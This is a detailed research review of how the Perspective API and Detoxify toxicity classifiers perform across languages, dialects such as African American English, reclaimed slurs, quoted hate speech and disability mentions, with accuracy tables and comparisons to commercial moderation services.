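A translated comment keeps the label that raters gave the English original, even if the translation is milder. If translation software turns a vicious insult into a polite word, the model learns to treat that word as toxic. Translated comments also contain few of the insults that native speakers would use, because English speakers wrote the originals. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) used test sentences in ten languages that native speakers had adapted from English instead of translating literally. Idioms, slurs and profanity needed the most rewriting.

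Translating the training data can also carry identity bias into a new language. If the software always translates "gay" with the same word, that word will be as strongly associated with toxic labels as "gay" was in the Wikipedia comments. A model trained on the Italian translations can therefore learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity, just as it can in English.

### How Perspective's new model reads text

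Jigsaw used to train separate Perspective models for individual languages. Many language models divide text using a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. A misspelling, an emoji or a word from another language then breaks into pieces that the network has rarely seen. Lees, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a single model for many languages that needs no fixed vocabulary:

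1. The model receives a comment as bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 that computers use to store text. An English letter takes one byte, "ö" takes two, and a Korean or Hindi character takes three. The model looks up a vector for each byte.
2. At each position, it considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes and combines the vectors in each block into one.
3. A small scoring network rates the four blocks, and the model converts the ratings into weights that add up to 1.
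4. The model adds the block vectors together in proportion to their weights.
5. It averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence, and passes the result to a transformer that produces the toxicity score.

The fourth step can be written as:

vector at position *i* = Σ P(*b*, *i*) × X(*b*, *i*)

X(*b*, *i*) is the vector for the block of *b* bytes at that position, and P(*b*, *i*) is its weight. If the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the result comes mostly from the three-byte block, which would suit a Korean character. Training adjusts the scoring network along with the rest of the model, so the model learns which bytes to group together.

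This design also helps with disguised words. Lees and colleagues replaced random letters in English comments with lookalike characters, such as "4" for "a". All the models got worse with more replacements, but the new one still outperformed the older Perspective model and two other multilingual networks.

#### Training on comments and web pages

Jigsaw first trained the network to reconstruct hidden parts of texts. It hid about 15% of each text, in stretches averaging 20 bytes. Half of the texts came from a private collection of 4.6 billion comments and messages, including some that websites had sent to Perspective. The other half came from web pages, with equal amounts from each target language.

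These texts were at most 512 bytes long, enough for 512 English letters but only about 170 Korean or Hindi characters. If the finished model has the same limit, it processes much less of a long Korean comment than of an English one.

Jigsaw then removed the part of the network that fills gaps in text and trained the rest on 38 million records to predict toxicity. The records came from comments sent to Perspective and translations of them into several languages, with labels from human raters. They covered 18 languages or variants, such as Hindi in Latin letters, but most were in English.

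On 9 December 2021, Jigsaw introduced its new model for Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Hindi and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English written in Latin letters. English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish stayed on older models at first, so a test of Perspective in one of these six languages in early 2022 is weak evidence about the new model.

### How accuracy varies by language

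Lees and colleagues compared their model with two other multilingual networks, a version of BERT that Jigsaw had pre-trained on comments and Google's general-purpose mT5. They trained all three on the 38 million records and tested them on other comments from Perspective's traffic. The table gives the AUCs for the larger version of their model, which Jigsaw deployed, and the larger of two versions of mT5.

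| Language | BERT | mT5 | New Perspective model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.982 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Chinese | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.832 | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| Dutch | 0.842 | 0.934 | 0.947 |
| Czech | 0.881 | 0.925 | 0.934 |
| Korean | 0.855 | 0.874 | 0.916 |
| Arabic | 0.762 | 0.900 | 0.908 |
| Russian | 0.803 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Japanese | 0.649 | 0.887 | 0.896 |
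| Polish | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.896 |
| Portuguese | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.888 |
| Indonesian | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| Average | 0.840 | 0.906 | 0.919 |

The new Perspective model has an average AUC of 0.919, but its accuracy varies widely by language. It ranks a toxic comment below a harmless one in about 2% of pairs in English and 18% in Indonesian. The older models performed almost as well as the new one in the languages they covered, with AUCs of 0.974 in English and 0.907 in Russian, so the main benefit of the redesign was support for more languages.

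These tests favour the new model because the comments came from the same source as its training data. The Kaggle contest used other comments and allows a rough comparison with Detoxify:

| Model | AUC on the 2020 contest |
|---|---|
| Winning Kaggle entry | 95.36 |
| New Perspective model, larger version | 93.67 |
| mT5 | 92.39 |
| Detoxify multilingual | 92.11 |
| New Perspective model, smaller version | 91.94 |
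| BERT pre-trained on comments | 91.04 |
| Older Perspective models, without Turkish | 87.70 |

Lees and colleagues retrained their models on translated contest comments for this test, so the results compare the designs rather than the service that websites used. They estimate that the winning entry was more than ten times the size of their model. The test also exaggerates Detoxify's lead over the older Perspective models, because they didn't support Turkish, Detoxify's best language. On the other five languages, the lead falls from more than four points to about three.

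#### A much lower result in Portuguese

Buzelin, Aquino and colleagues (2024), in *A Change in Perspective*, found a wider gap between languages. In June 2024, they ran Perspective on a set of English tweets and a set of Portuguese ones, each about 21% toxic. The AUC was 0.942 in English and 0.743 in Portuguese. Even at the best threshold for each language, Perspective found 74% of the toxic tweets in English and 40% in Portuguese.

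Differences in the labels probably explain part of this gap. The toxic label in the English set seems to cover most offensive language, whereas the Portuguese label covers only hate speech, which Perspective's toxicity score wasn't designed to identify. The Portuguese labels are also unreliable. The tweets labelled as hateful include the Portuguese for "This is unfair!" According to Röttger and colleagues, agreement between the annotators was only 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

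Buzelin and colleagues also trained a Portuguese version of BERT on these labels, and it outperformed Perspective after training on only 100 tweets. This supports training a custom model for a particular task, but the model did better partly because it could learn how this dataset defines hate speech. Perspective is probably less accurate in Portuguese than in English, though by less than the 20-point difference between the two AUCs.

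### Mixed and unsupported languages

Many people mix languages in one comment, which is a problem for systems that use a separate model for each language. Lees and colleagues collected comments in which two or more languages each made up at least a quarter of the text. The older models had an AUC of 0.716 on the comments from Perspective's traffic, and the new model had 0.902. The older models were at a disadvantage because Perspective didn't support some of the languages, a limitation that also affected people who wrote in them.

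Perspective did much worse on mixed Hindi and English in an independent test. Das, Saha and colleagues (2022) wrote 5,884 short test sentences for *HateCheckHIn* and counted a Perspective toxicity score of at least 0.5 as hateful. Perspective correctly classified 70% of the hateful sentences in ordinary Hindi, but only 30% of those that mixed languages or scripts.

| Hateful sentences | Share that Perspective flagged |
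|---|---|
| Direct threats in ordinary Hindi | 93% |
| English and Hindi, each in its own script | 66% |
| English and Hindi, all in Latin letters | 46% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 25% |
| English in Hindi script | 24% |
| Hindi in Latin letters, with a slur in Hindi script | 9% |

The 25% for Hindi in Latin letters is hard to reconcile with the AUC of 0.968 that Lees and colleagues report. Das and colleagues ran their test in December 2021, the month Jigsaw introduced the new model, so they may have used the old one. The threshold of 0.5 could also explain part of the difference, since AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. All the mixed sentences in the test were hateful, so it couldn't measure whether a lower threshold would have separated them from harmless ones.

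#### Detoxify in Korean

Unitary says to use the multilingual model only in English and the six contest languages. But the model is built on XLM-RoBERTa, which accepts text in many others, so it still returns a normal-looking score for them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested it on Korean sentences, half toxic and half neutral, in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*. Their results table labels the model an English RoBERTa, but their link for it leads to Detoxify's multilingual model.

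Detoxify's F1 was 33.3 out of 100. If this is the average of the F1 scores for toxic and neutral sentences, Detoxify probably labeled almost everything toxic or almost everything neutral, because a model that gave every sentence the same label would get this score. Another XLM-RoBERTa model, trained on toxic text in several languages, scored 79.3.

After Lee and colleagues trained Detoxify's model on Korean examples, its F1 rose to 91.9. So the base network could handle Korean, but Unitary's training had not enabled it to detect toxic Korean. The Korean-trained model scored only 70.0 on sentences the researchers had disguised, for example by respelling words or swapping syllables. Adding disguised examples to the training data raised this score to 86.9.

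### Scores that shift from one language to another

The same score can mean different things in two languages, even if a model ranks comments well in each. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found such a difference for German. They scored 2.7 million random tweets from 11 European countries in September 2022. The median toxicity score was 0.075 for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, compared with 0.023 for the other countries.

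German speakers might simply write more toxic tweets, so the researchers also compared tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with translations of the same tweets, scoring them in late 2023. The German tweets had a median score of 0.132, while their English translations had a median of 0.012.

Machine translation can remove insults, which would also lower the scores, so Nogara and colleagues tested the same software by translating Italian tweets into English. The scores hardly changed. They also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. These checks make it likely that Perspective, rather than the translation or the people tweeting, caused most of the difference.

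A moderator using Perspective with a threshold of 0.7 would remove ten times more of the German tweets than of their English translations. Across all the thresholds tested, the median increase was 430%.

Nogara and colleagues also conclude that the error is greater for more toxic German tweets, because the German score correlated at 0.9 with the difference between the German and English scores. But most English scores were close to zero, so the difference was usually close to the German score itself. The two would correlate strongly even if the error were no greater for more toxic tweets.

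#### An error with no known cause

The German scores also had spikes at particular values. Ten exact values made up more than 10% of all scores from German-speaking countries, while the scores in most languages formed a smooth curve. Scores for summaries of German Wikipedia articles had the same kind of spikes, so the problem wasn't limited to Twitter or to arguments about vaccines.

Umlauts didn't explain the unusual scores, since German tweets with and without them scored similarly, and tweets in Swedish, which uses similar letters, had no spikes. The researchers trained two simple classifiers to predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of the unusual scores, and neither did better than guessing. The cause may be an older German model, since Perspective hadn't moved German to its new model when Lees and colleagues described it. Jigsaw planned to move the remaining languages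 to the new model but retrained Perspective without public version numbers, so outsiders can't tell which model produced the scores.

Raising the threshold could bring the sensitivity in German back down, but the spikes are harder to correct. If many different tweets have exactly the same score, no threshold can separate the toxic ones from the harmless ones.

The shift also casts doubt on research that compares countries. Nogara and colleagues mention a study of Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory, which found more toxicity in German and Portuguese than in English. The German result may reflect how Perspective scores German rather than how toxic the messages were. Comparisons within German are safer because the shift affects both sets of texts.

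#### One threshold in three languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* provides more evidence that thresholds don't carry over. It has 36,582 short test sentences in ten languages, about 70% of them hateful. Jigsaw commissioned the work from Rewire, a company that specialised in detecting online hate. In February 2022, Röttger and colleagues used the sentences to test Perspective's "identity attack" score at a threshold of 0.5. Perspective offered that score in only three of the ten languages.

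They report F1 scores but not error rates. If about 70% of the sentences in each language are hateful, however, the error rates follow from the two F1 scores:

| Language | F1, hateful sentences | F1, harmless sentences | Estimated share of hateful sentences flagged | Estimated false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 84.2 | 47.6 | 93% | 64% |
| German | 84.1 | 54.9 | 89% | 53% |
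| Italian | 69.6 | 61.2 | 56% | 11% |

At the same threshold, Perspective flagged nearly all the hateful sentences in Portuguese but also most of the harmless ones. In Italian it flagged few harmless sentences but missed almost half of the hateful ones. This is consistent with Perspective giving higher scores in Portuguese and German. The false positive rates would be much lower for ordinary comments, because many of the harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, such as replies that quote hate speech to condemn it.

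The average of the two F1 scores is similar in all three languages, from 65.4 in Italian to 69.5 in German. The average alone hides a difference in the errors, which are mostly missed abuse in Italian and mostly false alarms in Portuguese.

The direction of the shift can depend on the score and the text. When Buzelin and colleagues tested the toxicity score on tweets, the best threshold was lower in Portuguese (0.48) than in English (0.59). A site therefore can't apply a fixed correction for each language and needs to choose its threshold using its own labelled comments.

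### Identity-term bias in other languages

Jigsaw's own test found that the new model had identity-term bias in some languages. Native speakers wrote template sentences in 12 languages, and these templates produced about 2 million examples, half of them toxic. Lees and colleagues calculated the three bias AUCs for each identity term and described the results as strong overall, with values above 0.7.

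A BPSN AUC of 0.7 is a low standard, because a harmless sentence about a group still scores higher than a toxic sentence about other groups in 30% of pairs. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", BPSN AUC was 0.5 or lower, which is no better than guessing. Perspective's first English model had the same problem before Jigsaw added harmless examples. The models for the new languages apparently did not benefit fully from that work.

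The test used the smaller version of the model, although Jigsaw deployed the larger one. The published charts also leave out identity terms that have no English equivalent, so they can't show bias about groups that are mainly discussed in one country.

Before the redesign, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* compared Perspective's scores for 198 phrases in English, French and German. After a polite opening sentence, "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. The German score could partly reflect higher scores in German overall. But German also had the largest differences between phrases that named different identities, which a uniform shift would not cause.

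#### Words from outside Europe and the United States

A list of English identity terms can miss words that matter in other countries. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021) searched for such words in 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. They picked out words that were unusually common in one country's tweets with high toxicity scores. Then they replaced "person" with each noun or name in 33 template sentences and measured how much Perspective's score changed.

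Some harmless words raised the score. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, while "You are a Californian!" scored 0.17. A prayer for "muslims" who were suffering scored 0.67, compared with 0.36 for the same prayer for "people".

Perspective also missed local insults, scoring a sentence with an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. The rest of the sentence was in English and Perspective did not yet support Hindi, so the example shows that the English model failed to detect a word common in Indian English tweets. Hartmann and colleagues cite it as evidence of bias across languages, but it doesn't show that the later Hindi model would miss the word.

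Ghosh and colleagues asked 25 people in each country to rate how offensive the words were. In India, words such as "muslim" and "feminist" raised Perspective's scores, although raters found them no more offensive than words that had little effect on the scores. In Nigeria, raters found the equivalent group of words more offensive than the researchers had expected, so outsiders can also misjudge which words are harmless.

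#### Can the bias cross from one language to another?

A model can wrongly flag identity terms in a language for which it had no labelled training examples. Röttger and colleagues trained a model closely related to XLM-RoBERTa, the base network of Detoxify's multilingual model, on hate speech labels in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. It misclassified 60% of positive statements about identity groups in Hindi and 52% in Arabic, but only 26% in Polish. None of these three languages was in its labelled data.

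These errors don't all come from identity terms, because the model flagged too much in Hindi and Arabic generally. For example, it misjudged about half of the Hindi sentences that insulted objects. The results still show that training in one set of languages can cause many false positives in another, and that the effect varies greatly between languages.

Perspective did much better on similar Hindi sentences. In Das and colleagues' test, it correctly treated as harmless about 96% of both neutral and positive statements about identity groups. Among harmless texts, it struggled most with replies to hate speech, wrongly flagging 70% of those that quoted the hateful statement.

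Perspective's accuracy in Hindi also depended on the group. It correctly classified 80% of the sentences about gay people, but only 59% of those about lower-caste people and 54% of those about Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system. Most of the sentences were hateful, so the lower figures probably reflect missed hate rather than false positives. None of the nine groups in Jigsaw's 2019 competition is a caste.

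## Which dialects and kinds of speech do these models misjudge?

Perspective and Detoxify tend to overrate the toxicity of African American English, reclaimed slurs, quoted hate speech, friendly swearing and sentences about disability. Jigsaw addressed this problem for words such as "gay" by adding harmless examples to the training data. That is unlikely to correct most of these errors, because raters called many of the words involved toxic, and whether such words offend often depends on who says them and to whom.

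### African American English

African American English (AAE) is a dialect spoken by many African Americans and some other people. It includes harmless uses of words that are rude in other dialects. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and its AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%.

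Sap and colleagues looked for the source of such errors in two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. The first has 24,783 tweets, each marked as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second has 99,996, each marked as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect with a model built from US census data on race and 60 million tweets with known locations. The model uses only a tweet's words to estimate the probability that it is in African American English (AAE) or in "white-aligned" English.

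The workers were more likely to call a tweet offensive (correlation 0.42) or abusive (0.35) the more it resembled African American English. Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each collection and compared each network's errors on new tweets in the two dialects.

| Training data | Error | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | Non-offensive tweets classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
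| First collection | Offensive or hateful tweets classified as neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Second collection | Non-abusive tweets classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Second collection | Abusive, hateful or spam tweets classified as none of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The networks flagged too much African American English (AAE) as offensive and missed too much offensive text in white-aligned English. These errors were measured against the workers' own labels, so they are in addition to any bias in those labels. The error rates wouldn't hold for ordinary tweets, since about 77% of the first collection was labelled offensive.

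When Sap and colleagues left out all the tweets containing a given word, almost all the correlations between dialect and labels persisted. The exception was the "hateful" label in the second collection, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without two reclaimed forms of the n-word. Correcting a short list of words would therefore fix only part of the problem.

#### What telling raters about dialect changed

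A model learns to reproduce raters' labels, so if raters see only the text and mark a friendly greeting in AAE as offensive, the model learns to give similar greetings high toxicity scores. This differs from "gay", where the main problem was a shortage of harmless comments containing the word. The training data may already contain plenty of harmless AAE, but adding more won't help if raters keep marking it as offensive.

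Sap and colleagues tested whether giving crowd workers more information would change their labels. They showed 1,351 tweets to three separate groups and collected five answers per tweet from each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the third was told the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in AAE.

| Information given to workers | "Offensive to you" | "Offensive to anyone" |
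|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information made workers less likely to say that a tweet could offend anyone, but only the author's likely race made a statistically significant difference to whether the workers themselves were offended.

However, Sap and colleagues also told the second and third groups that certain words are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Some workers may simply have applied that rule, so the experiment can't show how much knowing the dialect alone would have changed their labels. It does show that a company could get different labels from a similar pool of workers by changing the instructions. The researchers didn't train a model on the new labels, so the labels' effect on a model's errors remains untested.

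#### Tests of Perspective and Detoxify

Sap and colleagues also collected scores from Perspective, a separate model, in December 2018. The scores correlated with AAE at 0.31 and 0.45 on the two labelled collections, but at only 0.06 on 100,000 random tweets, which means that dialect accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in scores on those tweets.

The way researchers gathered the tweets may explain part of this difference. The first collection began with a search for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, so it probably contains unusually many words whose meaning depends on the speaker. The figure for random tweets is low, but there could still be a serious gap among the few that score above a moderator's threshold. The study doesn't report how many tweets in each dialect Perspective would flag.

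A gap in average scores between dialects doesn't prove that a model is wrong. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect, and acknowledge that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tried to separate dialect from swearing. They ran Perspective, Detoxify's unbiased model and another Detoxify model, apparently the original, on three kinds of text:

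- 500 tweets, half of them in AAE
- transcripts of 634 YouTube film reviews
- transcripts of 181 interviews with African American and white speakers.

One study counted the expressions in each text that appear in a dictionary of African American English (AAE) with more than 1,800 entries. Among tweets with none of these expressions, the top fifth had Perspective scores of 0.25 or higher, compared with around 0.55 or higher among tweets with at least one.

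The researchers then used regression to estimate how strongly each feature of a text is linked to its toxicity score when the other features stay the same. Higher numbers in the table mean a stronger link between AAE expressions and toxicity scores.

| Texts | Perspective | Detoxify original | Detoxify unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.22 | 0.18 | Not significant |
| YouTube reviews | 0.25 | Not significant | 0.13 |
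| Interviews | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Swearing had a much stronger link with the scores, with figures for tweets of 0.86 for Perspective, 0.95 for the original Detoxify model and 1.28 for the unbiased one. But swearing doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because Resende and colleagues' results did not change significantly when they repeated the analysis without swear words.

This study's measure of dialect is its weakest part. In the interviews, white speakers from Ohio averaged 0.97 expressions from the study's dictionary per sentence, and African American speakers averaged 0.96. The dictionary must therefore include many expressions that are also ordinary English, so a high count is poor evidence that someone is speaking AAE.

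The study's paired examples are few but easier to interpret. When the researchers respelled "I can't forget you" phonetically as "Cant fuhgit you", the score rose from 0.04 to 0.24 in Perspective, from 0.03 to 0.76 in Detoxify's original model and from 0.02 to 0.53 in the unbiased one. Neither sentence contains profanity or an identity term, so the spelling alone must have raised the scores. At 0.7, the threshold Unitary suggests starting with, the original model would flag the respelled sentence even though it is harmless.

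### Reclaimed slurs and LGBTQ speech

Some LGBTQ people exchange mock insults as a friendly way of learning to cope with hostility. Linguists call this mock impoliteness. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. Many of their accounts received higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts.

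That ranking shows that average toxicity is a poor guide to which accounts are hateful. It does not by itself prove that Perspective scored the tweets wrongly, because the toxicity score is meant to capture rudeness, and a white nationalist can promote racism in polite language. The researchers found better evidence of error when they read individual tweets, where Perspective did not account for the different meaning that conventionally offensive words had in LGBTQ speech.

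Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, examined reclaimed slurs more systematically. "Gender-queer" here covers transgender and non-binary people. The researchers took 109 tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles and replaced the slur in each with others from a list of eight. Six gender-queer annotators then judged the resulting sentences, two per sentence. Each annotator judged a sentence twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming the author was an outsider.

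The annotators considered 15.5% of the sentences harmful from a member of the group and 82.4% harmful from an outsider. Part of this difference came from the instructions, under which most of the listed kinds of harm, such as using a slur as an insult, counted only if an outsider did them. The annotators also disagreed more about outsiders, and the researchers left out sentences where the two judgements were directly opposed.

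Dorn and colleagues tested Perspective's newer multilingual model and a RoBERTa-based version of Detoxify, probably the unbiased model. The clearest test used 464 sentences whose wording, such as "us", showed that the author belonged to the group. Only 4% of the sentences that Detoxify flagged and 8% of those that Perspective flagged were harmful.

Those figures sound worse than they are because so few of the sentences were harmful. The published rates are consistent with 15 harmful sentences out of 464, so if a tool flagged sentences at random, only about 3% of its flags would be correct. The false positive rate is more informative. The same figures imply that Detoxify flagged about 45% of the harmless sentences and Perspective about 19%.

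The figure for Detoxify is probably too high for ordinary posts by gender-queer people. Dorn and colleagues chose the original tweets partly because Detoxify had scored them as highly toxic, so the test included a disproportionate share of its likely mistakes. Perspective may also have done worse than it would on a random sample, since the two tools were trained on some of the same comments.

Both tools also missed much of the text that annotators considered harmful when it came from outsiders. Detoxify caught 47% of it and Perspective about 28%, so neither tool simply flags every slur. Making them more lenient would wrongly flag fewer reclaimed slurs but miss even more abuse.

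### Quoting hate speech to oppose it

People who argue against hate speech often repeat it. Philosophers call this mentioning words, as distinct from using them. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the stereotype, while someone who writes that this charge "arises from medieval stereotypes" mentions it in order to reject it. A moderator who explains which insulting comment they deleted is also mentioning the insult, not using it.

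Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this distinction on pairs of hateful statements and replies written by experts. The statements covered many kinds of hate, with or without slurs. The table compares three of Perspective's scores with results from two OpenAI language models, now several generations old.

| Tool | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements missed |
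|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, insult | 4.4% | 61.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

These percentages all match a whole number of replies out of 90, so Perspective's toxicity score probably flagged 18 of 90 (20%). The reported margin of error is 7.5 percentage points, and the true rate for similar replies could be from about 12% to 28%. The rate may be higher for some kinds of quotation, as it was for the Hindi replies in *HateCheckHIn*.

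Perspective's insult score flagged few replies but missed most of the hate. A trade-off between these two kinds of error could explain that result, but it doesn't explain all of Perspective's errors, because GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer replies and missed less hate than Perspective's toxicity score did. The replies usually show that the writer disagrees with the hateful statement, so many of Perspective's mistakes here come from poor analysis of the text rather than missing information about the speaker.

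Results from the language models support that explanation. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of replies when it failed to recognise that they were only mentioning harmful language, compared with 4.5% when it recognised the mention. These figures include replies to misinformation as well as hate speech. Gligorić and colleagues also reduced the errors by explaining the difference between using and mentioning harmful language in the model's instructions, which suggests that the pattern isn't only due to some replies being harder on both tasks. Users can't give Perspective or Detoxify such instructions.

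### Mentions of disability

People describe disabilities in so many ways that a list of identity terms is hard to make complete. *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2020) found that mentions of disability biased two existing classifiers of English text, more strongly with some wordings than others. Correcting a model's response to one phrase therefore might not correct its response to another phrase for the same disability. The study also found social biases in a public collection of text and identified them as a likely cause.

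The problem extends to models trained on Jigsaw's data. Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, built 1,126 test sentences and ran them on two toxicity models, one for each of Jigsaw's first two competitions. Both models showed strong negative bias on sentences that mentioned disability. They may be Detoxify's original and unbiased models, which were built for the same competitions.

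The second competition's score covered only one disability-related group, people with a psychiatric or mental illness, so a model could win without improving on comments about blindness or wheelchair use. *Automated Ableism* (2023) tested widely used models on real social media posts and template sentences. It reports that the models tended to classify sentences as toxic solely because they contained disability-related terms.

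Mentioning an identity can also lower a sentence's score. The hate speech detectors in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* gave lower scores to sentences that mentioned disabled people, which would make them more likely to miss abuse. A site that wants to protect disabled users therefore needs to test for missed abuse as well as false alarms.

### When a high score for swearing is correct

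Hanu and Thewlis warn that Detoxify tends to score swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", even in humorous or self-deprecating comments. They add that this could create bias against vulnerable minority groups. Dorn and colleagues cite an estimate that about one in thirteen tweets contains a swear word, so this tendency could affect a lot of text.

One defence of the models is that they are meant to predict how raters react to a comment, not what its author intended. Jigsaw's labels record those reactions, so if most raters would call an affectionate insult toxic, a high score correctly predicts their label. By this standard, part of the gap between dialects isn't model error, because it reflects words that raters found rude.

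This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the score as a judgement of the writer's motives. But it doesn't excuse errors where a model contradicts the raters' own labels, such as the 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets that Sap and colleagues' first network flagged. It also doesn't settle whose reaction should count. In their experiment, workers given no extra information were offended by 26.9% of AAE tweets but thought that 42.5% could offend someone, so the same raters' answers depended on which readers they were asked to consider.

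Jigsaw's assumption that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful as a general rule. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so such content may attract some readers even if it repels others. Predicting how Jigsaw's raters would label a comment might still be useful to a news site with a broad readership, but it is a poor basis for moderating conversations between drag queens and their friends.

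Outsiders can measure Perspective's bias against African American English, but they can't tell whether it comes from the raters, the raters' instructions or the comments the raters saw, as Hartmann and colleagues point out.

### What a model can decide without knowing the speaker

Perspective and Detoxify score text without considering who wrote it, so they must sometimes be wrong if the right label depends on the author. In Dorn and colleagues' data, the share of sentences judged harmful rose from 15.5% when the author was a group member to 82.4% when the author was an outsider. Ignoring small differences between the two sets of sentences, the label changed with the author for roughly 67% of sentences at least.

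Suppose a fraction *q* of the people posting these sentences belong to the group, and the text gives no clue about which ones do. Even the best possible model would then have an error rate of at least:

minimum error rate = 0.67 × the smaller of *q* and (1 − *q*)

If half the authors belong to the group, the model gets at least 33% of the posts wrong. If 90% do, as might happen in a forum for transgender people, the minimum falls to about 7%, because the model can treat every author as a member of the group. A site's operators can therefore avoid many errors if they know roughly what share of their users belong to the group, without identifying individual users.

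However, the text often contains clues about the author's identity. In Dorn and colleagues' data, 464 of the 752 sentences with a usable judgement for group members clearly implied that the author belonged to the group. Errors on those sentences are failures to use the available evidence. Errors on the other 288 are more excusable because those sentences lack such clear clues, though a good model might find weaker ones in some of them.

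More context doesn't always make a model more accurate. When Dorn and colleagues told LLaMA 2, a 2023 language model from Meta, that the author belonged to the group, its F1 for harmful sentences was 0.30, compared with 0.31 without this information. When they also gave it four worked examples with explanations, F1 rose to 0.53, but 60% of the sentences it flagged were still harmless. Newer models may do better.

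Hartmann and colleagues recommend that future tools accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, and report when it is missing. They acknowledge that this would reduce privacy. To recognise a reclaimed slur this way, a site might have to store a user's sexuality or gender identity, which could expose the people it is trying to protect.

Raising the threshold requires no personal data, but it would let through more abuse. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) note that their concern about blocking legitimate speech is in tension with the worry that hate speech drives marginalised users off a platform. Both errors can harm the same gay or transgender users, if a site removes their jokes and leaves up the insults strangers send them.

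## How do they compare with commercial moderation services on unfamiliar text?

On text unlike its training data, Perspective usually separates harmful posts from harmless ones less well than OpenAI's moderation service. In a 2024 test of five services on four datasets, it was near the top for accuracy only on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw itself had labelled. On random samples of tweets, Perspective generally beats openly available academic models but still makes far too many errors to remove posts automatically. Detoxify is harder to compare because the largest tests didn't include it. In small tests on hate speech datasets, it does about as well as Perspective.

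### What makes a comparison fair

A detector has an advantage on text that resembles its training data. In the model cards that describe Perspective's models, Jigsaw reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on comments held back from training. In the 2024 test, Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. Harder text may explain some of the drop, but a result on Civil Comments is a poor guide to how Perspective will perform elsewhere.

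The tool and the test also need to use similar definitions. Hate speech is narrower than toxicity because it attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a race or religion. "Artists are parasites to our society" is toxic by Jigsaw's definition, but it isn't hate speech because artists aren't a protected group. If researchers use Perspective's toxicity score to detect hate speech, they will count some correct scores as errors.

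Several of the studies below reduce this problem by using Perspective's "identity attack" score. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test on reader comments from German newspapers, instead counts a comment as hate speech if any of six Perspective scores exceeds the threshold, so profanity alone could be enough.

The choice of threshold can also change which tool looks better. *Digital Guardians* gives 0.7 to 0.9 as the recommended range for research with Perspective, but many researchers use 0.5. A fair comparison therefore needs both the AUC and the error rates at a stated threshold.

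### Five services on four datasets

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud. At the time, Perspective and OpenAI's service were free, while scoring 1,000 comments of 300 characters each cost about $0.30 with Amazon, $0.40 with Microsoft and $1.50 with Google Cloud.

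The researchers used English text from four datasets:

- Civil Comments, from which they took 50,000 news-site comments. This is the closest match to Perspective's training data, and Jigsaw probably trained on many of the same comments.
- HateXplain, with 14,000 short social media posts, in which the hate is mostly explicit.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), with 33,000 posts, many of which imply a stereotype without stating it.
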